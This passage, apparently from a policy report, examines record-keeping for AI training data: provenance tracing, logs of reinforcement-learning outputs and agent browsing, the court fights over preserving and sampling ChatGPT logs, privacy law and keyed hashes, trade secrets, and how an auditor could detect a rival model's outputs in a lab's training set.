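Rewriting can turn one document into ten, or combine three into one. The lab can still trace the new text to its sources if the rewriting program passes on the identifiers of all its inputs. Otherwise, the hash of the new text won't match anything. Xue's tool tries to repair broken links by looking for old records with a similar meaning. In a test where about 10% of records were edited, 5% were deleted and 5% were new, it assigned a source to 96–98% of the resulting records.

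In the largest test, about 10,000 of the 100,000 records had been edited, but the similarity search matched 13,222, so it apparently gave some 3,000 new records a source they didn't have. The test also left most of the text unchanged, while a lab that rewrites a whole dataset changes every record. A similarity search can suggest where a text came from, but the lab should label the result as a guess.

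Changes to the mixture during a run are easier to record. The training program can log the step at which the lab changed the weights of its datasets, and a list of the documents in training order would take 120 GB at 8 bytes each. The log also has to cover restarts. When training becomes unstable, developers sometimes go back to an earlier checkpoint and skip some of the data, as Google's researchers reported doing for PaLM in 2022. The final weights don't descend from the abandoned steps, so a simple list of everything the program loaded would be misleading.

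### Reinforcement learning and web agents

Reinforcement learning programs usually discard the model's answers after using them, but storing them is affordable. A billion answers of 10,000 tokens each would take 40 TB, about as much as the pretraining text. The lab can't save space by regenerating the answers later, because small rounding differences can change what the model writes.

To interpret an answer later, the lab needs to know which prompt it responded to, which version of the weights produced it, who or what scored it, and whether it affected training. The weights change after every training step, and in large systems some machines still generate answers with older weights after others have switched to newer ones. The scorer may be another model, with its own version and instructions.

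Thousands of machines produce these records at once. If they all added to a single hash chain like the one Ojewale and colleagues built, each machine would have to wait for the one before it. Xue's tool avoids this by letting each process write to its own file and merging the files later. A lab could do the same, then combine the hashes from all the machines into one Merkle root after each training step. This should work, but Xue tested the tool on text pipelines, not reinforcement learning.

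Agents that browse the web during training add sources nobody chose in advance. Suppose an agent practises answering research questions, opens 20 pages per attempt, and learns from the attempts that score well. The text of those pages influences what it writes. Since pages change, the program should save a copy of each one, or at least a hash and the time the page was opened. With 100 million attempts and 50 kB a page, the copies would fill 100 TB, or less if many attempts open the same pages.

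No lawyer can approve two billion page visits, so the lab can only write rules beforehand, such as a list of blocked sites, and record which version was in force. The lab would still struggle to keep another company's model outputs out of the data, because an agent may come across an unlabeled page of chatbot answers.

### Old datasets

Labs reuse data for years, and much of it predates any serious record-keeping. Xue says that users can't add provenance to an existing dataset retroactively. A lab can compare old files with public datasets and dated copies of the web, but a match may show only where the same text was available, not where the lab got its copy or what terms it accepted.

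A lab can recover some facts from invoices, emails and old code, and engineers who worked on the data may remember more if they haven't left. This takes many hours for each dataset, so it makes sense to start with the ones the lab still uses and those most likely to cause legal trouble. For the rest, the lab can hash the files as they are now and mark their origin as unknown. The hash at least prevents the lab from swapping the files later without detection. Where the origin matters enough, the lab may have to stop using the old copy and license a new one.

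### How detailed a record is practical now

| Level | What the lab records | Practical now? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Who supplied the data, how and on what terms | Yes | Reviewers' time; suppliers who give false or incomplete answers |
| Dataset | Versions, processing steps, mixture and order | Yes | Getting every team to use the same system |
| Document | Origin, hash and links to earlier versions | Yes for new data, with some engineering; often impossible for old data | Rewriting, deduplication and missing history |
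| Token: position | Which document each stretch of the training file came from | Probably, if the lab already has document records | Tests so far are small |
| Token: influence | How each token affected the weights or an answer | No | Computation and storage |

Every frontier lab can keep source and dataset records today, including for reinforcement learning, where the "dataset" is the stored set of prompts, answers and scores. Document records are the most useful next step, because they let a lab remove one contributor's work without deleting the rest of the dataset. In Xue's test on 10,000 Wikipedia records, a contributor who asked to withdraw had worked on 99 of them. With only a dataset-level record, the lab would have had to delete all 10,000.

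Finding those 99 records doesn't remove their influence from a trained model. Xue also tried two methods of erasing contributors' text from a small language model. The more effective one did less damage to the rest of the model when it used the provenance records than when it used random ones. Yet the model could still reconstruct 50% to 88% of the targeted answers from partial prompts.

A regulator could reasonably require document-level records for all data that a lab acquires after a set date, and accept "unknown" for older data if the lab explains how it tried to find the missing information. Without a set date, labs could keep using the gaps in their old records as a reason not to document new data.

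## Privacy, secrecy and how long to keep records

A lab that has the money to keep detailed records may have promised to delete some of them. An audit trail is most useful when it is complete and permanent, but a person who deletes a chat about her divorce expects it to disappear. Labs also keep their methods for building training data secret, and each extra record adds to what could leak.

The New York Times and other publishers have fought OpenAI since 2024 over access to ChatGPT's logs, which they wanted as evidence in their copyright case. OpenAI objected that giving them access would violate its users' privacy.

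### The order to stop deleting

The publishers claim that ChatGPT reproduces their articles for its users. If it does, the logs should contain examples. OpenAI kept tens of billions of conversations, but if a user deleted one, OpenAI erased the text from its systems within 30 days of the deletion.

In January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, refused to make OpenAI keep everything. On 13 May, however, she ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, *Order*, 2025).

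OpenAI argued that the conversations it already kept were enough for a representative sample, which is true only if deleted conversations resemble the others. A sample of the remaining conversations would miss the user in Wang's own example, which she quoted in her further *Order* (2025) three days later. That user gets around the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and deletes his history.

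OpenAI (2025) replied in its June appeal that the publishers had no evidence that users behave this way, and that the argument made no sense for its programming interface (API), where it deletes logs after 30 days whatever they contain. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order anyway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete data because they might be infringing copyright. A company that collects outputs against a provider's terms has an even clearer reason to delete its history.

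The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API traffic, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu. It also didn't affect API customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI never stores their prompts or answers.

Wang had told the parties in May that the order was "not forever", as Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also agreed to keep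 preserving logs from accounts linked to 89 web domains listed by the publishers. Most of these domains look like news sites.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read some of the logs. OpenAI (2025) explained in its November appeal that it compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage, where it can search only limited metadata, such as the date. To find every conversation that mentioned the Times, it would have had to decompress billions of them.

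The two sides therefore negotiated a sample. The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million and finally accepted 20 million, which they picked from a list of metadata. OpenAI then retrieved the conversations, decompressed them and began removing identifying details.

OpenAI planned to search this sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. The publishers had estimated that 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations (0.001% to 0.006%) would be relevant, but they asked for the whole sample. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all of it, and on 2 December she refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026.

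Lee (2026) explains in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that conversations without any news articles could still be relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for. Conversations selected only by search terms would not show that. Stein relied on three safeguards: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing protective order that restricts how the lawyers may use the data. He also distinguished conversations that users had voluntarily submitted to a company from illegally wiretapped calls.

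OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it has complied, using controls that stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, reports that in March 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, but this figure needs confirmation.

The publishers alleged that OpenAI had deleted millions of the selected conversations, substituted others, and redacted the addresses of the publishers' own articles, according to MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI*. On 9 July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked for sanctions, claiming that OpenAI had misrepresented its ability to search its training data and that it already held large stores of searchable, de-identified logs. Their main evidence is the April testimony of an OpenAI employee, but the public version of the motion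 blacks out his admissions, as Crane-Newman notes in *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI*.

OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026) reports that in August the company asked the court to reject sanctions that could stop OpenAI itself from relying on the 20 million conversations. The main question of fair use was still undecided on 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

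### Outputs as evidence: feasibility, cost and privacy

OpenAI started preserving text prompts and answers within days of the May order, so a provider can keep this material at very large scale. Retrieving it was much harder. The publishers first asked for logs in May 2024, and Stein didn't settle what they would get until 20 months later. Lawyers spent much of that time arguing, but they would have had less to dispute if OpenAI had been able to search its logs from the start.

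The cost of complying with the preservation order is uncertain. OpenAI said full compliance would take months of engineering time, but the amounts are blacked out in the public version of its appeal. If the publishers are right about the searchable stores, OpenAI exaggerated the difficulty. The legal costs are clearer. AsiaOne reports that the Times has spent more than $28 million on its cases against AI companies, including a separate lawsuit against Perplexity.

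Forced retention can also drive customers away. The programmer Simon Willison called the order a "massive competitive disadvantage" for OpenAI, since API customers could switch to a provider whose retention promises a court had not overridden.

Removing names doesn't make conversations anonymous. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* criticises Judge Wang for trusting "anonymization" too much. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches with users' names replaced by numbers, and two New York Times reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. People tell a chatbot far more than they type into a search box. The protective order reduces the danger considerably, because only a limited group can read the ChatGPT logs, while anyone could download AOL's. The Times was also reluctant to share its own logs. OpenAI (2025) pointed out in a November letter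 that the publishers had called producing 82,150 of them overly burdensome.

A sample like this would be almost useless for tracing output collection. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations, the sample contained one in every thousand. Of 12,000 answers like those the vendor collected from Orrin-4, it would contain about 12, with the account details removed. The sample also came from the consumer version of ChatGPT, while a company collecting training data would probably use the API.

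### Retention periods and zero-retention contracts

These are the main terms that the three largest American providers published in 2025. They change fairly often.

| Provider | Consumer conversations | Ordinary API traffic | Zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 30 days | By agreement; prompts and answers never logged |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training | 30 days | By agreement, with exceptions for misuse and legal duties |
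| Google | 18 months by default; 72 hours if the user turns off the activity setting; up to three years for conversations that human reviewers have seen | 55 days, to detect abuse | Available on its cloud platform if the customer turns off certain features |

All three make exceptions for legal demands. Anthropic can also keep scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven years, and prompts and answers for up to two years if its systems flag them as violations.

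A 30-day limit is shorter than some campaigns that providers have reported. The one Anthropic attributed to Alibaba lasted about six weeks, so a provider that noticed it only on the last day would have lost about the first two weeks of answers.

After deleting prompts and outputs, a provider usually still has invoices, payment details, the account holder's name and daily token totals. It may also have the time, model version and length of each request. These records can show that an account bought a suspicious amount of output from a particular model, but not whether the account requested maths solutions or customer emails. Nor can they link any answer to a rival's dataset. For a zero-retention customer, the provider may have little more than billing records. Providers could ask such customers to accept audits of how they use the outputs, since provider logs don't record this.

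### Minimisation, erasure and hashes

European data-protection law makes indefinite retention hard to justify. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and keep it only as long as that purpose requires. People can ask the company to erase their data, but it can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim or must keep it by law. A provider could probably rely on this exception to preserve the logs of a group of suspicious accounts. It would be much harder to justify keeping everyone's conversations forever in case a dispute arises.

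The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, but the AI Act requires automatic logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, unless data-protection law provides otherwise. These logs record events and need not contain every conversation.

A hash kept in place of the text may still be personal data. The GDPR covers information about anyone whom the holder, or somebody else, could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. If a provider stores the hash of a ten-digit phone number, for example, anyone with the hash can recover the number, because there are only 10 billion such numbers and a good graphics card can hash all of them in seconds.

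Nobody could guess a 400-word conversation this way, but someone who already has a copy could hash it and find out which account it came from. Auditors want to be able to do this, but it also makes the hash information about a person. European regulators have treated hashed data as pseudonymous, and so still personal, since at least 2014. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymous data can be personal for the company with the key but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone.

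A provider can exploit this distinction with a keyed hash. It computes

$$h = H(k, x)$$

where $x$ is the text and $k$ is a secret key that it creates for each user. Without $k$, nobody can test a guess. When a user asks for erasure, the provider deletes the text and the key and leaves $h$ in the log, so the chain of hashes stays intact. The remaining value no longer reveals anything, and there is a good argument that it has stopped being personal data, though regulators might not accept it in every case. The provider has also lost the ability to match that user's conversations with a rival's data.

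### Trade secrets

Labs also cite competition as a reason to keep records of their training data from outsiders. OpenAI cited the "competitive landscape" and safety when it withheld details of GPT-4's training data. A lab may run hundreds of experiments to find out which filters and mixture weights work. A competitor who reads the results can skip the experiments, and the lab can't take the information back. Lists of suppliers and prices would help rivals bid for the same data. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so labs worry about each additional reader.

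Serving logs also contain other companies' secrets. OpenAI told the court that its business customers trust it with confidential plans and legally privileged documents, and those customers never agreed to an audit.

These are good reasons not to publish the records, but weaker reasons to withhold them from an auditor bound to confidentiality. A lab can also say whether a particular archive entered the training data without revealing the mixture. In its court case with the Times, OpenAI let the other side search its training data on machines OpenAI supplied, and the data did not become public.

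That arrangement also had problems. In 2024, OpenAI changed the set-up of one machine and wiped the folder structure on a drive where the publishers had stored their search results. The publishers accused OpenAI of destroying evidence. OpenAI says the publishers had asked for the change, were using a temporary drive incorrectly, and only had to run the searches again. An auditor should be able to store her notes and results on equipment that the lab doesn't control.

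An auditor who studies one lab's filters and joins a rival three months later could take the main ideas with her, even if she signed a confidentiality agreement. Labs can reasonably ask for a waiting period before auditors change jobs, and for separate teams to examine the contracts and the technical recipe.

### Records as evidence against their keeper

Some lawyers would advise a lab not to keep detailed records, because its opponents could use them in court. For example, a source field that reads "downloaded from a pirate library" would be evidence against the lab.

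*Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued over pirated books, shows how much this could cost. Anthropic had kept more than seven million pirated copies, and its $1.5 billion settlement covered about 480,000 works, or roughly $3,000 each. American courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, which would have come to about $72 billion. The judge had already ruled that the training was fair use, although AsiaOne describes the settlement as payment for training on pirated books. Anthropic's exposure came from how it had acquired and kept the copies, which a source entry records.

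However, the same ruling protected Anthropic where it could show that it had bought the books. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed copies, which the judge accepted. A lab without receipts would struggle to tell its lawful copies from the others.

Deleting records later is also risky. If an American company destroys electronic records to keep them from an opponent in a lawsuit, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to the company. Machine Herald describes a separate dispute in the OpenAI litigation over deleted training datasets known inside the company as Books1 and Books2.

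A lab that never recorded its sources is legally safer than one that deletes the records after a complaint. If record-keeping is voluntary, the risk of liability may therefore discourage labs from doing it, especially those with the worst sources, which have the most to gain from leaving them unrecorded. That risk is a poor argument against requiring records. Lawmakers could encourage honesty by limiting the use of audit files in lawsuits, but authors would then lose some of the best evidence of what happened to their books.

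### An auditor's question in month 14

Several designs try to preserve evidence without keeping everything. To compare them, suppose the vendor collected its 12,000 answers from Orrin-4 in month 0 and sold them to the lab soon after. In month 14, an auditor with access to both companies asks whether this customer's outputs entered the lab's training set. In this example, the dispute over the sale never reached court, so the lab still has D1, the conversations as it bought them.

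**Metadata without content.** The company behind Orrin-4 has deleted the answers but kept the account, time, model version and number of tokens for each request. The auditor can confirm that the vendor made about 12,000 requests. She can also count the tokens in each of D1's answers and compare the counts with the log. If lengths were spread evenly over 1,000 values, five consecutive lengths would match at a given point in the log by chance about once in $10^{15}$ tries. Such a match could be strong evidence, but only if the vendor kept the answers in order and didn't trim them. The log also shows when and how much each customer used the model, which some customers would consider private.

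**Keeping hashes after deleting the text.** The company keeps a keyed hash of every answer and deletes the text after 30 days. The auditor hashes the rows of dataset D1 with the same key and checks the log for matches. A long answer that matches exactly almost certainly came from the account in the log. A match on a short answer such as "Yes" doesn't show where it came from, and any edit to an answer prevents a match.

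If the lab had kept only the rewritten conversations in D3, she would probably find no matches. The company could hash overlapping passages as well as whole answers, so that a partly edited answer would still match in places. A 450-token answer contains 401 passages of 50 tokens. At 32 bytes each, their hashes would take up 12.8 kB, about seven times as much as the text. Keeping one hash in 20, selected by a fixed rule based on the hash's value, would cut this to about 640 bytes. But rewriting an answer in a new style would change nearly every passage, leaving few or no matches.

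A user's right to erasure creates another gap, because a dishonest collector could ask the provider to destroy the key. The GDPR gives this right to people, not companies, so the provider could refuse a request from a business account unless the logs contained someone's personal data. It could also state in its contracts that it keeps the keys for two years.

Under tiered retention, the company keeps full text for 30 days, hashes and metadata for two years, and full text from suspicious accounts for longer. The agreement to preserve logs from 89 domains was a version of this. Tiered retention works well if the company suspects the right accounts before their full text is deleted. The vendor's 12,000 requests would probably not have drawn attention, so by month 14 the auditor would have only the hashes and metadata.

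**Inspection on the premises.** The company keeps the full text in its own building and lets the auditor search it there. She can compare the actual answers with D1 and, if the lab recorded which row came from which, trace them into D3. This would give her the most reliable answer. It protects trade secrets better than sending out copies, but it doesn't help users who were promised deletion, since the company must still hold their conversations in month 14.

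| Design | Could it answer the question in month 14? | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Perhaps, if the order and lengths survived | The subject and wording of the requests |
| Keyed hashes | Yes for unedited answers, if the lab kept D1 | Rewritten answers; users whose keys are gone |
| Tiered retention | As for hashes, unless the company flagged the account | Full text from accounts that looked ordinary |
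| Inspection of full text | Yes, with row links in the lab's records | Users' control over deletion; independence from the company's machines |

Keeping keyed hashes with metadata for two years seems the best compromise for ordinary API traffic. The auditor could compare the records on the lab's premises and tell the company behind Orrin-4 only how many rows matched. The two companies could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the items two lists share without revealing the rest.

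She would still need the lab's records to answer the second half of the question. A match with D1 shows that the lab had the answers, but only the links to D3 and the log of run R1 show that it trained on them. If the vendor had a zero-retention contract, the company behind Orrin-4 would have hashes to compare only if the contract let it keep them.
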